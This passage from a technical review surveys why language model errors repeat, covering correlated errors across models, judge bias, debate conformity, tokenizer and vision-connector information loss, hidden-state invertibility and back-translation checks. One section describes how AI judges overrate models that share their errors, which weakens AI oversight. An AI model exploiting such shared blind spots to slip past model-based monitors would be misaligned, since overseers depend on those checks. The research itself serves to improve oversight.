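A second model's value depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues used Guanaco-33B, a smaller open-weight model, to check GPT-3.5. Combined with rewordings, Guanaco had an AUROC of 0.88 on one set of open questions, compared with 0.81 for GPT-3.5's own answers to the rewordings. On the other set, it scored lower than GPT-3.5, at 0.73 compared with 0.77. On the questions about senators, Guanaco and another small model often declined to answer, so they caught fewer than half of the false claims.

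The largest counts of shared errors come from multiple-choice tests. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, the figures would have been 33% and 13%.

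Models from the same company shared more errors, but on the first leaderboard accuracy mattered more, with more accurate models sharing more errors. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when two models from different companies are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time if both have average accuracy, and about 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

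Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that errors become more similar as models improve. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the researchers adjusted for accuracy:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that two models choose the same option if each picks according to its own probabilities, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the same chance for two independent models of equal accuracy that spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If both models are right 80% of the time and there are four options, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is about 0.65. An observed agreement of 0.76 then gives a $\kappa_p$ of about 0.31.

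$\kappa_p$ rose with accuracy among 130 models that were grouped by accuracy and compared only with models from other developers. This only partly confirms the earlier result, because these models come from the same leaderboard as the earlier 349.

Both studies probably overstate how far models share false beliefs about the world. Test writers try to make some wrong options tempting, so even unrelated models would choose the same ones more often than chance. When the answer key is wrong, models that give the true answer are also counted as sharing an error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models in a comparison had "missed". All 37 chose the same option on one question, and 36 did on six others, in some cases because the test was flawed. Mistakes in the key make up a larger share of the apparent errors of more accurate models. If 2% of the answers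 in a key are wrong and a model gives the true answer to those questions, they account for 4% of its apparent errors when it scores 50%, but 20% when it scores 90%.

### A second model as judge

When one model judges another's answers without a reference answer, it can miss errors that both models make. In tests by Kim, Garg and colleagues, the judge marked an answer right if it matched its own, so a wrong answer passed whenever the judge had made the same mistake. Judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the judge. They underestimated the accuracy of stronger models because they marked right answers wrong when their own answers were wrong.

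Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when judges assessed free-text answers to difficult questions. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be right, compared with 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions with known answers, the Llama model scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with correlations between similarity and score of 0.35 to 0.65 after adjustment for accuracy. A judge from another company can therefore favour a model whose errors resemble its own.

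### Debate between models

In a debate, models see one another's answers and may change their own. Hu (2026) points out in *One Axis, No Brake* that a change is harmful if the original answer was right. Blocking only harmful changes therefore requires knowing which original answers were right, which is the problem the debate was supposed to solve.

Hu had models answer a multiple-choice question, showed them how many other models had supposedly chosen a different answer, and asked again. Confidence scores, token probabilities and hidden states partly distinguished right original answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.89 across six model families. A classifier trained on the models' written reasons for changing their answers did slightly worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.46.

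In larger groups, the final consensus depended on the members' starting answers. On questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, the consensus was right 71% to 100% of the time, depending on the run, when most members began with the right answer, and 0% to 32% of the time when most began with a wrong one. Increasing the group from 6 to 24 members made no difference. Groups of different models were right 60% to 66% of the time, while their best member alone was right 71% to 77% of the time.

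A model shown a panel's answers made about 2.2 times as many harmful changes when the panel unanimously supported a wrong answer as when it was divided.

These experiments test conformity more than debate, because the models saw vote counts but no arguments. Hu cites a study by Du and colleagues in which debate improved accuracy, and one by Wu and colleagues in which it entrenched errors. Zhu and colleagues, whom Hu also cites, found that debate worked better when the models started from varied answers and took account of well-calibrated confidence.

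Arguments can help when they contain a step that another model can check. If one model claims that 3691 isn't prime because 7 divides it, another can do the division and find a remainder of 2. A misremembered date usually comes with no such step, so other models can only compare it with what they learned from much the same texts.

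## What can be lost before the model starts to answer?

A model can also repeat an error because its encoder discarded a detail it needed. Every sample, and any self-review, then starts from the same incomplete input. A second model helps only if its own encoder keeps the detail.

### Two inequalities

Let $X$ be a detail of the input, such as a digit on a scanned page, $Z$ the encoded input and $Y$ the model's answer. The model computes its answer from the encoded input, so the path runs from $X$ to $Z$ to $Y$. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero if the two are unrelated. The data processing inequality, a standard result of information theory, is

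$$I(X;Y)\le I(X;Z)$$

The answer can't contain more information about the detail than the encoded input does. Longer reasoning and more samples don't change this limit. The inequality holds only if $Z$ includes everything the model receives, because other parts of the input may reveal the detail. On a cheque, for example, the amount in words may identify a digit that the scan has blurred. Training can improve the model's guesses on average, but it adds no information about this particular page unless the page was in the training text.

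Fano's inequality converts missing information into a minimum error rate:

$$H(X\mid Z)\le h(P_e)+P_e\ln(K-1)$$

Here $H(X\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty about the detail that remains given the encoded input, $K$ is the number of values the detail can take, and $P_e$ is the error rate of any method that guesses the detail from the encoded input. $h(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$ is the entropy of a choice between two options. If a smudge leaves all ten digits equally likely, the remaining uncertainty is $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats, and the inequality requires an error rate of at least 90%. If the encoded input determines the digit, the left side is zero and the inequality sets no minimum error rate.

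### A digit with two readings

Suppose an encoder gives the digits 1 and 7 the same code, and the true digit is 1 in 70% of these cases. The remaining uncertainty is 0.61 nats. With two options, the last term of Fano's inequality is zero, so the error rate must be at least 30%.

A model that always answers 1 achieves this minimum. Its samples all agree, so semantic entropy is zero whether the digit is 1 or 7. If a model instead samples in proportion to the odds, 70% of its answers are 1 and 30% are 7. It is wrong more often, in 42% of samples, but ten samples all agree only about 3% of the time, so a user can see that the digit is ambiguous. The samples still can't show which digit is on the page, and a majority vote among many of them would be wrong about 30% of the time.

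Resampling therefore misses lost information only when the model's answers don't reflect the resulting doubt. At temperature 0.5 the doubt is harder to see, because ten samples all match about 19% of the time. Training that rewards correct answers can remove the doubt from the answers altogether, since always answering 1 earns the reward in 70% of cases, while sampling in proportion to the odds earns it in only 58%. If only the temperature hides the doubt, the token probabilities before temperature scaling still show it, but after such training they may not.

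### Different texts, same tokens

In *The Foundations of Tokenization* (Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues, 2024), a tokenizer consists of an encoder, written $\tau$, which turns text into tokens, and a decoder, written $\kappa$, which turns tokens back into text. The tokenizer is exact if

$$\kappa(\tau(x))=x$$

for every text $x$. Two different texts can't have the same tokens in an exact tokenizer, because the decoder couldn't return both of them. An encoder that never gives two inputs the same code is called injective.

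Many tokenizers lose information because they normalize the text before splitting it. Gastaldi and colleagues list converting capitals to lower case, stripping accents, removing punctuation and making all spaces uniform. Information is also lost when a tokenizer replaces every character missing from its vocabulary with the same "unknown" token. The tokenizer of Google's older T5 models can't represent curly brackets, which, according to *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), makes those models a poor fit for many programming languages.

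*Morpheus* (2026), a study of tokenizers for Turkish, measured how often decoding returned exactly the original text. Two common types of tokenizer did this for 98.7% of running text. They failed where preprocessing had changed a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2, merged several spaces into one, or dropped invisible characters. Another tokenizer rewrote word endings to a standard form, turning *saatlerde* ("at the hours") into the non-word *saatlarda*.

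Losing a superscript can produce a self-consistent error. If someone asks for 10² + 1 and the superscript formatting is lost, the model receives 102 + 1. It can calculate correctly and answer 103 in every sample, even though the right answer is 101. A user who rewrites the question as "ten squared plus one" will get a different answer and notice the problem. The model's own rewordings won't reveal the error, because they are based on the text it received without the superscript.

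These losses are avoidable. *Morpheus* attributes most of them to preprocessing rather than to how the tokenizers divide words. Byte-level tokenizers, which process text as the bytes computers store it in, can represent any character and reproduce the original text exactly.

Timor, Mamou and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem while developing a method in which a small model drafts text for a larger one with a different tokenizer, described in *Accelerating LLM Inference with Lossless Speculative Decoding Algorithms for Heterogeneous Vocabularies*. They encoded and decoded the first 100 characters of randomly chosen news articles with five tokenizers, and one failed to return the original text. They classify that tokenizer as not injective, but a failed round trip doesn't prove this, because the tokens may have preserved a space that the decoder then removed.

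The software around a model can discard far more text than a tokenizer does. If a program cuts off the end of a contract that exceeds its length limit, the model receives the same input whether or not the last page contains an exception. Other programs split long documents into chunks and give the model only those that a search selects. The model may receive the chunk that sets a fee of £400 but not the next one, which exempts members, and every sample will then give £400 as a member's fee. Repeating the whole process exposes the error only if the search selects different chunks.

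### Images

An image passes through more steps than text. A vision encoder divides the image into small squares called patches and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. In many models, a small network called a connector then converts these vectors into the form the language model uses. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studied the connectors of three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. All three start from 576 patch vectors. LLaVA's connector keeps the same number, Qwen2.5-VL's merges them into 144, and Idefics2's reduces them to 64.

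One test asked whether images that were similar before the connector were still similar after it. For each image $x$, the researchers found the $k$ most similar images before and after, and calculated the share that stayed the same:

$$R(x,k)=\frac{|N_{\text{before}}(x,k)\cap N_{\text{after}}(x,k)|}{k}$$

The share was around half for LLaVA and Idefics2 and about 10% for Qwen2.5-VL. To test whether this reshuffling did harm, the researchers used the vectors to search a collection of bird photographs for other pictures of the same species. The table shows how often the first five results included a match.

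| Model | Before the connector | After the connector |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 21.8% | 17.2% |
| Idefics2 | 30.8% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11.7% | 26.4% |

The paper's text reports a fall of 41.4% for LLaVA, but these figures give a relative fall of 21%.

Qwen2.5-VL had the greatest reshuffling, yet its searches succeeded more than twice as often after the connector as before it. By the data processing inequality, the connector can't have added information about the photograph, so it must have made existing information easier for a similarity search to use. The lower figures for the other two models may likewise mean that information became harder to use, not that it disappeared.

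In the second test, Li and colleagues looked for losses in particular parts of an image. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the original patch vectors from the connector's output, and measured the error for each patch. In one photograph, the fifth number was 8, but LLaVA answered 18. Patches showing that number were among the ten with the largest reconstruction errors. Across a larger set of photographs taken by blind and partially sighted people, LLaVA was less accurate when the errors were larger in patches relevant to the question, but not when they were larger elsewhere.

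The results for captions also varied by model. The researchers scored captions by their similarity to human-written captions. On one set of photographs, Idefics2 scored 41 on the quarter with the largest reconstruction errors and 66 on the quarter with the smallest. Qwen2.5-VL's scores were not clearly related to the errors.

A successful reconstruction proves that the information survived, but a reconstruction may also fail because of the reconstructing network, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Their own comparison suggests that the choice of network matters a great deal. For the same LLaVA connector, replacing a simple reconstructing network with a more complex one raised the average error from 0.050 to 0.237 on the photographs by blind and partially sighted people. LLaVA's connector also outputs four times as many numbers as it receives, so its output size doesn't force it to discard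 anything. The patch-level results are reasonable evidence of which details LLaVA and Idefics2 struggle to use, but weaker evidence that those details are gone.

### Does the model itself lose the input?

After tokenization, a language model mixes the tokens together through many layers of arithmetic, and one might expect it to lose details there as well. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, argue that it almost never does. If $s$ and $s'$ are two token sequences, and $r(s;\theta)$ is the hidden state at the last token of a model with parameters $\theta$, they prove that, with probability 1,

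$$s\neq s' \implies r(s;\theta)\neq r(s';\theta)$$

The result covers the usual kind of language model, which reads from left to right and has a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length. The model's components must be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. Its parameters must start at random values drawn from a continuous distribution, and it must be trained with a finite number of ordinary gradient steps, which are small adjustments to the parameters that reduce its error.

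The proof treats the squared distance between the hidden states of two sequences as a function of the model's parameters. Because the model's components are real-analytic, this function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameter values with zero volume, which a random draw has zero probability of hitting. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing parameters that give the two sequences different hidden states, which they do by making the model attend to the first token at which the sequences differ. They then show that gradient steps can't move a region of parameter values with positive volume into the zero-volume set. The number of possible sequences is finite, so the result holds for all of them at once.

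Experiments support the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same hidden state. They also give an algorithm that recovers the input one token at a time by trying candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed hidden state.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search on GPT-2. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% with more search steps and more candidates per token. Most failures involved common function words. The original algorithm recovered all 100 prompts in a comparison in the same study. Both methods used the hidden states at every position, which is easier than using only the hidden state at the last position.

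The theorem applies to tokens, so it doesn't help if 10² and 102 have already become the same tokens. It also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. The smallest version of GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and hidden states of 768 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, there are at most $2^{12{,}288}$ possible hidden states, fewer than the number of possible 800-token prompts, so some prompts must share a hidden state. Nearly all 800-token prompts are gibberish, and the limit hardly matters for ordinary text.

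The main limitation for checking answers is that two hidden states can differ in ways that don't affect the answer. The theorem doesn't require the difference to be large, or the model to have learned what the difference means.

### Information the model has but doesn't use

Letter counting is a simple example. A tokenizer may turn "strawberry" into two or three tokens. Decoding them gives back the exact spelling, so nothing is lost, but the model receives numbers and must have learned which letters each one stands for. If it can spell the word out letter by letter and then count correctly, it had the information before it started to answer.

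Numbers raise a similar problem. Some tokenizers group digits from the left, so 1337 becomes 133 and 7. All the digits survive, but the place value of 133 now depends on how many digits follow it. In *TokEval*, a set of tests for tokenizers, Meister (2026) cites a study by Singh and Strouse in which changing how the tokenizer handled digits altered accuracy on mathematical tasks by about 20%.

Altıntaş and colleagues compared 14 small models that were identical except for their tokenizers. All of them struggled with decorative Unicode characters, such as letters inside circles, and with technical notation. One model's tokenizer works directly with bytes and can represent every such character, so lost characters can't explain that model's difficulties.

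Where a fact appears in a long text can also determine whether a model uses it. In *Self-Consistency Falls Short!* (Byerly and Khashabi, 2024), eight models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, answered questions about 10, 20 or 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer. Accuracy was highest when that document came first or last. With 30 documents, Qwen2.5-7B was about 15 percentage points less accurate when the document with the answer was in the middle. The document's text was the same in every position, so the drop came from how the model used it.

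Repeated sampling didn't solve this. When the models had to name which of 30 documents contained the answer, and that document was near the end, all eight samples were wrong in nearly 60% of cases. The samples may have named different documents rather than agreeing on the same wrong one. But in one example the researchers describe, seven of eight samples relied on the first document when the answer was in the last. Doubling the samples to 16 raised accuracy in answering the questions by less than one point.

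Byerly and Khashabi also tested seven sets of longer tasks, such as summarising reports and answering questions about stories. Combining eight samples improved results by a statistically significant amount in only three of 56 model-task pairs. On six of the seven sets, GPT-4o selected one of the eight samples as the best, so a poor result could reflect its choices as well as the samples. The seventh set, which was multiple-choice, used an ordinary majority vote, and no model improved significantly on it.

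Newer models may be less affected by where the relevant document appears. For models that still have this problem, a user can shuffle the documents between samples. A model that finds the answer only when the relevant document is in certain positions will then give varying answers instead of repeating the same mistake.

### Checks on the input side

Checks on the input can help distinguish a detail that the encoder discarded from one that the model received but didn't use. The table lists the expected result for each case.

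| Check | Encoder discarded the detail | Model has the detail but doesn't use it |
|---|---|---|
| Decode the encoded text and compare it with the original | Texts differ | Texts match |
| Change the detail and ask again | Answer stays the same | Answer stays the same |
| Ask for a transcription and compare it with the original | Detail wrong, unless guessed | Detail usually right |

Decoding needs no language model, so it is fast and gives the same result every time. Meister measures the share of texts that come back exactly as they were and the character error rate. The error rate is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the decoded text into the original, divided by the original's length. A low error rate can hide an important loss. If 10² loses its superscript, the error rate is 33% for those three characters alone, but only 0.03% for a page of 3,000 characters. The text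 fails the exact comparison in both cases.

*BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) describes such a check on a tokenizer for Indian languages. Its developers encoded and decoded 1,000 sentences in 11 languages and compared a digital fingerprint of each result with that of the original. All 1,000 matched. The check catches truncation only if it uses the whole original document for comparison, not just the part the program passed on. It rarely works for images, because most image encoders have no matching decoder.

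Changing a detail tests the whole path from input to answer. In the scanned-digit example, someone could replace the 1 with a 7 and ask again. If all ten samples change from 1 to 7, the answer depends on the digit, and by the data processing inequality the encoded input must contain information about it. A smaller shift could be chance, so each version needs several samples. If nothing changes, the encoder may have discarded the detail, the model may not have used it, or the detail may not matter to the question.

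Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, applied this idea to whole images. They measured how well a model predicted the correct text when it received the real image, the same image with its patches shuffled, and a plain grey one. If $L$ is the average prediction error, the information the model takes from the image is

$$L_{\text{grey}}-L_{\text{real}}=(L_{\text{grey}}-L_{\text{shuffled}})+(L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{real}})$$

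The first bracket measures what the model gets from the patches regardless of their order. The second measures what it gets from their arrangement, which it needs for reading.

Their tests on small models included digits in answers about documents. With a pretrained vision encoder, the model got 62% of these digits right when given only a grey image, and 90% when given the page. Without the encoder, the page improved accuracy by only two to three percentage points. Smaller patches didn't make the model without the encoder use the arrangement of document images more. Ge and colleagues found that larger public models without a separate vision encoder used the arrangement far more, so models can learn to use it without one.

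The 62% also shows why a convincing transcription doesn't prove that the model read the page. A model can guess many digits without seeing them, perhaps because dates and round amounts are predictable. A better test uses content it can't guess. The chance of guessing eight random digits is one in 100 million, so a correct transcription shows that the digits reached the model. If the model then uses a different number in its answer, the problem is in how it used the digits.

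A model's transcription should be compared with the original page, not just with the model's answer. If the model receives the same code for 1 and 7, it may write 1 for a 7 in both the transcription and the answer. The two would then match, but comparing the transcription with the page would reveal the error.

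## Does translating a text back find errors that resampling misses?

Comparing a transcription with the original page can expose an error that every sample repeats. Back-translation applies the same idea to translated text. One translator translates a text into another language, a second who hasn't seen the original translates it back, and a reader compares the result with the original. The method comes from cross-cultural psychology, where researchers give the same questionnaire to speakers of different languages and often can't read the translations themselves. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, credit a 1970 article by Richard Brislin with establishing back-translation as a test of translation quality.

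### How a round trip can expose a repeated error

Back-translation is a partly external check because the reader compares the result with the source text. Suppose a model translates "The pump will eventually stop" into German and writes "eventuell", which means "possibly". If it makes this mistake in all ten samples, they agree and semantic entropy is zero. A faithful back-translation gives "The pump may stop", and anyone who reads English can see that the meaning has changed.

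The mistake can also stay hidden. If the back-translator translates "eventuell" as "eventually", the original sentence comes back intact. This is more likely when one model does both translations, because whatever made it confuse the two words in one direction may also make it confuse them in the other.

| | Back-translator keeps the meaning of the translation | Back-translator restores the expected meaning |
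|---|---|---|
| Translation is right | Texts match, and the reader rightly accepts it | Texts match, and the reader rightly accepts it |
| Translation is wrong | Texts differ, and the reader finds the error | Texts match, and the reader misses the error |

A match is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. A mismatch isn't conclusive either, because an error in the back-translation can make a correct translation look wrong.

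Suppose a model translates 1,000 sentences and makes a serious error in 50 of them. The back-translator repairs 20 of these errors, so the reader finds only 30, a recall of 60%. The back-translator also garbles 76 of the 950 correct translations, so the reader flags 106 sentences, and precision is 28%. Of the 894 sentences that pass, 20 are wrong, or 2.2%, compared with 5% before the check. A bilingual reviewer needs to read only the 106 flagged sentences to correct the errors found.

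How much back-translation adds to resampling depends on which errors the back-translator repairs. Suppose resampling finds the 25 of the 50 errors that vary between samples and misses the 25 that appear in every sample. If the back-translator repairs 40% of each group, the round trip finds 15 of the repeated errors, and the two checks together find 40 of the 50. If all 20 repairs fall among the repeated errors, the round trip finds only 5 of them, and together the checks find 30.

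Drawing several back-translations can reveal an error that the back-translator repairs only some of the time, but not one that it repairs in every sample. If it repairs a particular error in 40% of samples, the chance that three independent back-translations all hide the error is about 6%.

### Older translation systems

Two studies from 2022 compared internal and external detectors on translations from the same small German-to-English model. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, selected 3,415 of about 1.3 million translations because various detectors had marked them as suspicious. Professional translators judged 60% of these to be correct and 9% to be hallucinations, which the study defines as translations detached from the source. The other 31% contained less severe errors. In one hallucination, a sentence about moving into a room and opening the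 windows to enjoy the view became "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

One internal detector measured how much a translation disagreed with ten others of the same sentence. To produce the ten, the researchers randomly switched off parts of the network on each run, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. They then calculated the average similarity between the original translation $y$ and the new ones $h_i$:

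$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{SIM}(h_i,y)$$

This detector works on the same principle as resampling, but the randomness comes from the network instead of the choice of token. It found a good proportion of the hallucinations. The average log-probability of the tokens found more, required no extra translations, and did about as well as COMET, a trained metric that compares a translation with a human one.

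COMET-QE, a version of COMET that needs no human translation, scores a translation against its source, yet it found fewer than half as many hallucinations as the simple measures of uncertainty. It missed almost all the translations that had nothing to do with the source. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that such metrics were trained on too few very bad translations.

Resampling can fix many of these hallucinations. For 200 translations with a low log-probability, the researchers generated ten alternatives each and used COMET-QE to choose the best, which raised the share of correct translations from 33% to 85%. Translations unrelated to the source were the hardest to improve, and many contained long passages that appeared often in the training text.

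Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, tested other detectors on the same 3,415 translations. They count 323 hallucinations instead of 294 but the same number of correct translations, so the two studies appear to classify 29 errors differently.

The new internal detector estimates how much each output word depends on the source and how much on the words already written. One of the external detectors, LaBSE, converts the source and the translation into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. Another uses an entailment model that works across languages, and multiplies the probability that the source entails the translation by the probability of the reverse.

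| Detector | Evidence | AUROC, all hallucinations | Precision at 90% recall, all hallucinations | AUROC, no relation to source | Precision at 90% recall, no relation to source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token log-probability | Internal | 0.83 | 14% | 0.94 | 31% |
| Source contribution | Internal | 0.85 | 13% | 0.99 | 67% |
| COMET-QE | External | 0.70 | 14% | 0.66 | 6% |
| Similarity (LaBSE) | External | 0.92 | 26% | 0.99 | 70% |
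| Entailment in both directions | External | 0.91 | 24% | 0.99 | 60% |

The two best external detectors were nearly twice as precise as token log-probability, but about three quarters of the translations they flagged were not hallucinations. For translations unrelated to the source, the internal measure of source contribution did about as well as the external detectors.

These figures don't include a detector based on disagreement, so they compare resampling with external evidence only indirectly, through token log-probability, which beat disagreement in the first study and lost to LaBSE in the second. The sample also makes it hard to predict performance on ordinary text, because it contains only translations that at least one detector had already flagged. Hallucinations were therefore far more common than usual, and the correct translations may have been unusually hard to recognise as correct.

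LaBSE failed to detect most of the less severe errors. As with the misread cheques, a general similarity score may barely change when a translation says 300 hours instead of 30. A reader who compares a back-translation with the original word by word is more likely to notice the extra zero, but neither study tested back-translation.

The result for source contribution may also not hold elsewhere. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, provoked hallucinations in an English-to-Chinese model by misspelling words, changing capitals or inserting a token. The source contributed slightly more to these hallucinations than to normal translations. The hallucinations differed from normal translations in that the contribution came from a few source tokens and hardly changed from one output word to the next.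 The studies measured contribution differently, and provoked hallucinations may differ from natural ones.

All three studies used small models built only for translation, so their rankings may not apply to current general-purpose models. Later experiments have tested round trips directly on general-purpose models.

### Bad translations that come back perfect

Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, describes 2005 research by Harold Somers showing that round-trip translation can be misleading. A bad translation of the idiom "tit for tat" came back as perfect English, which can happen when a system replaces each word separately and then reverses the replacements. Somers also scored translations and their round trips with BLEU, which is based on the word sequences a text shares with a reference, and found almost no correlation between the two sets of scores.

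Later research was more favourable to using round trips to judge whole systems. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) cites a study by Aiken and Park in which people's ratings of round trips correlated with the quality of the one-way translations. Oksanen cites a 2020 study by Moon and colleagues, who scored round trips by meaning instead of shared words. Their scores correlated well with human ratings of whole systems but only weakly with ratings of single sentences.

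Round-trip translation can rank systems correctly while hiding many of their errors. Suppose one system makes serious errors in 5% of sentences and another in 10%, and the back-translator repairs 40% of the errors from each. The systems appear to have error rates of 3% and 6%, so the better one still ranks first. This ranking helps someone choose a system, but someone checking a medication instruction needs to know whether that sentence is right. The ranking can also be wrong if the worse system's errors are easier to repair.

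More recent evidence, from an unusual setting, shows a stronger correlation for single sentences. *MAS-Bai* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) translated Bai, a language of south-western China, into Chinese. Traditional Bai writing borrows many Chinese characters for their sound, and models often misread them as ordinary Chinese words. A separately trained model translated each Chinese draft back into Bai, and a program scored how well the result matched the original in overall meaning and in certain important characters. If the score was below 0.85, the system tried again up to three times and kept the best draft.

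Two bilingual researchers rated how well 150 first drafts preserved the meaning. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the round-trip scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The scores are useful for deciding which drafts to revise first, but they rank many individual drafts too high or too low. The correlation may also be partly due to the difficulty of the language, since very bad drafts are easier to tell from good ones than nearly right drafts are.

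The quality of the back-translator mattered. Zheng and colleagues' system had a BLEU score of 14.1 when they trained the back-translator on 250 sentence pairs and 16.2 when they trained it on 5,000. Without back-translation and revisions, the score was 12.9. The extra attempts could explain some of the gain over the version without revisions, but they are less likely to explain the gain from a better-trained back-translator, because the limit of three attempts stayed the same.

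### Round trips as a test of current models

Round-trip translation is an attractive way to test multilingual models because it requires no reference translations. The judge compares two English texts, so it doesn't need to be better at the other language than the model it is assessing.

Skorobogat and colleagues built a benchmark called Lost in Translation from 200 English texts. A model translates each text through four languages in turn and then back into English. The benchmark uses eight language sequences, including Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian, and Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, so each model makes 1,600 round trips. Grok 4.1 Fast judges the results, deducting 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A text needs a score of at least 80 to pass, so one critical error fails it, but it can still pass with two or three major errors.

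On the three sequences of languages with plenty of training text, 97% of the texts translated by Gemini 3 Flash passed. On the African and South American sequences, 59% passed, compared with 32% for the next best model. Each text went through five translations, so if each translation independently preserved 95% of the texts, about 77% would pass. A failure also doesn't show which translation damaged the text.

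In a separate test with one intermediate language at a time, the researchers compared round-trip scores with ratings from LMArena, a website where users vote on the answers of competing models. The rank correlation was 0.94 across only six configurations, three models each with and without extended reasoning. This means the two rankings differ by a single swap of neighbours. A random order would match at least that closely in 6 of 720 cases, so the agreement is unlikely to be an accident. But it concerns whole models and doesn't show how many wrong sentences looked right after the round trip.

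To address Somers's objection, Skorobogat and colleagues wrote 60 more texts with idioms, ambiguous words and other features known to cause trouble in round trips. The average pass rate was 41%, compared with 53% on the main benchmark, and the models ranked in much the same order. The researchers read some of the intermediate translations and found that stronger models often carried awkward wording back into English instead of correcting it. They conclude that models that follow instructions well largely avoid the problem Somers raised.

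The similar rankings only weakly support that conclusion, because both come from round trips, and a model that repairs its own mistakes would score too high on both sets of texts. The intermediate translations are better evidence, but bilingual readers would have to mark the errors in them before anyone could measure how often models hide errors.

Burkert and colleagues use a simpler round trip in their benchmark, from English into one of 29 languages and back. They tested 53 models using judges from three companies, and checked the judges' ratings against those of professional annotators. Average translation quality had a correlation of 0.86 with the amount of web text in each language, on a logarithmic scale. A low score doesn't show whether the model wrote poorly in the other language or misread the text when translating it back into English.

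In their other task, models that translated competently were often near chance at recognising ungrammatical sentences that linguists had written to be difficult. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the usual mistake was to accept an ungrammatical sentence. The judge of a round trip reads only English, so the comparison won't reveal a grammatical error in Finnish that leaves the meaning clear.

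### Planted errors in farm machinery manuals

The most direct measurement of hidden errors comes from Oksanen, who used manuals for farm machinery such as rakes and seed drills. He took existing translations in 24 languages and planted one error in each of 5,332 test items. The errors were of six kinds. Some items had a wrong number or unit, an opposite such as "on" for "off", or "should" in place of "must". Others lacked a "not" or a condition such as "after cleaning".

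Because each error was planted in the text, the results don't depend on whether a translation model would have repeated it in every sample. The experiment measured only the back-translation step. For each item, a set of rules checked whether the back-translation contained the planted error, restored the original meaning or did neither. Only the first outcome counted as detection.

Oksanen used two versions of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small open-weight model for European languages. One was the standard model, and he trained the other on ten manuals from the same manufacturer, with the translations as input and the English text as the target. He gave both the same prompt, an instruction to translate exactly and not correct the content.

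He also trained the same model to read the English text and the translation together and report any difference, which requires no back-translation. The training data contained correct pairs and pairs with planted errors. The table shows the percentage of errors this checker detected. It excludes missing-condition errors because the rules often disagreed with Oksanen's own reading of those items.

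| Planted error | Back-translation, standard model | Back-translation, trained model | Trained checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 97 | 93 | 85 |
| Unit | 100 | 88 | 62 |
| Opposite word | 70 | 60 | 93 |
| "Should" or "may" for "must" | 94 | 30 | 96 |
| Missing "not" | 85 | 66 | 98 |
| All of these | 87 | 67 | 90 |

The standard model's back-translations revealed most of the errors. Training the back-translator on the manufacturer's own manuals made it hide many more, especially weakened obligations. For example, the trained model translated a planted Estonian sentence saying that used oil *should* be collected as saying that it *must* be.

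Much of this comes from the training data. In 40% of the pairs where the English text contained an obligation such as "must", a faithful back-translation of the other text contained none. Many languages use an imperative where English uses "must be checked", so the model learned to write "must" whether or not the translation called for it. The trained model's back-translations hid 71% to 73% of the weakened obligations in text that closely resembled the training manuals. They still hid 37% to 49% in new text, so the model had learned general patterns as well as particular sentences.

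Ordinary measures of translation quality did not reveal the problem. After training, the back-translator's COMET score rose from 80.0 to 84.9, and the overlap between its output and the English manuals rose even more. Both measures compare the back-translation with the original English, so a model scores higher when it restores that English. On new text, however, an automatic judge found that the share of back-translations with the same meaning as the English fell from 81% to 68%.

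The comparison step can also hide errors. The automatic judge, a model called Clef, usually treated "must" and "should" as equivalent. When Clef did the comparison, training appeared to make almost no difference to detection. Oksanen then compared 117 back-translations with the English himself, without knowing which version of the model had produced them. He saw the weakened obligation in all nine of the standard model's examples and in none of the trained model's nine. His answers matched those from the rules in 85% of the 117 cases and those from Clef in 66%.

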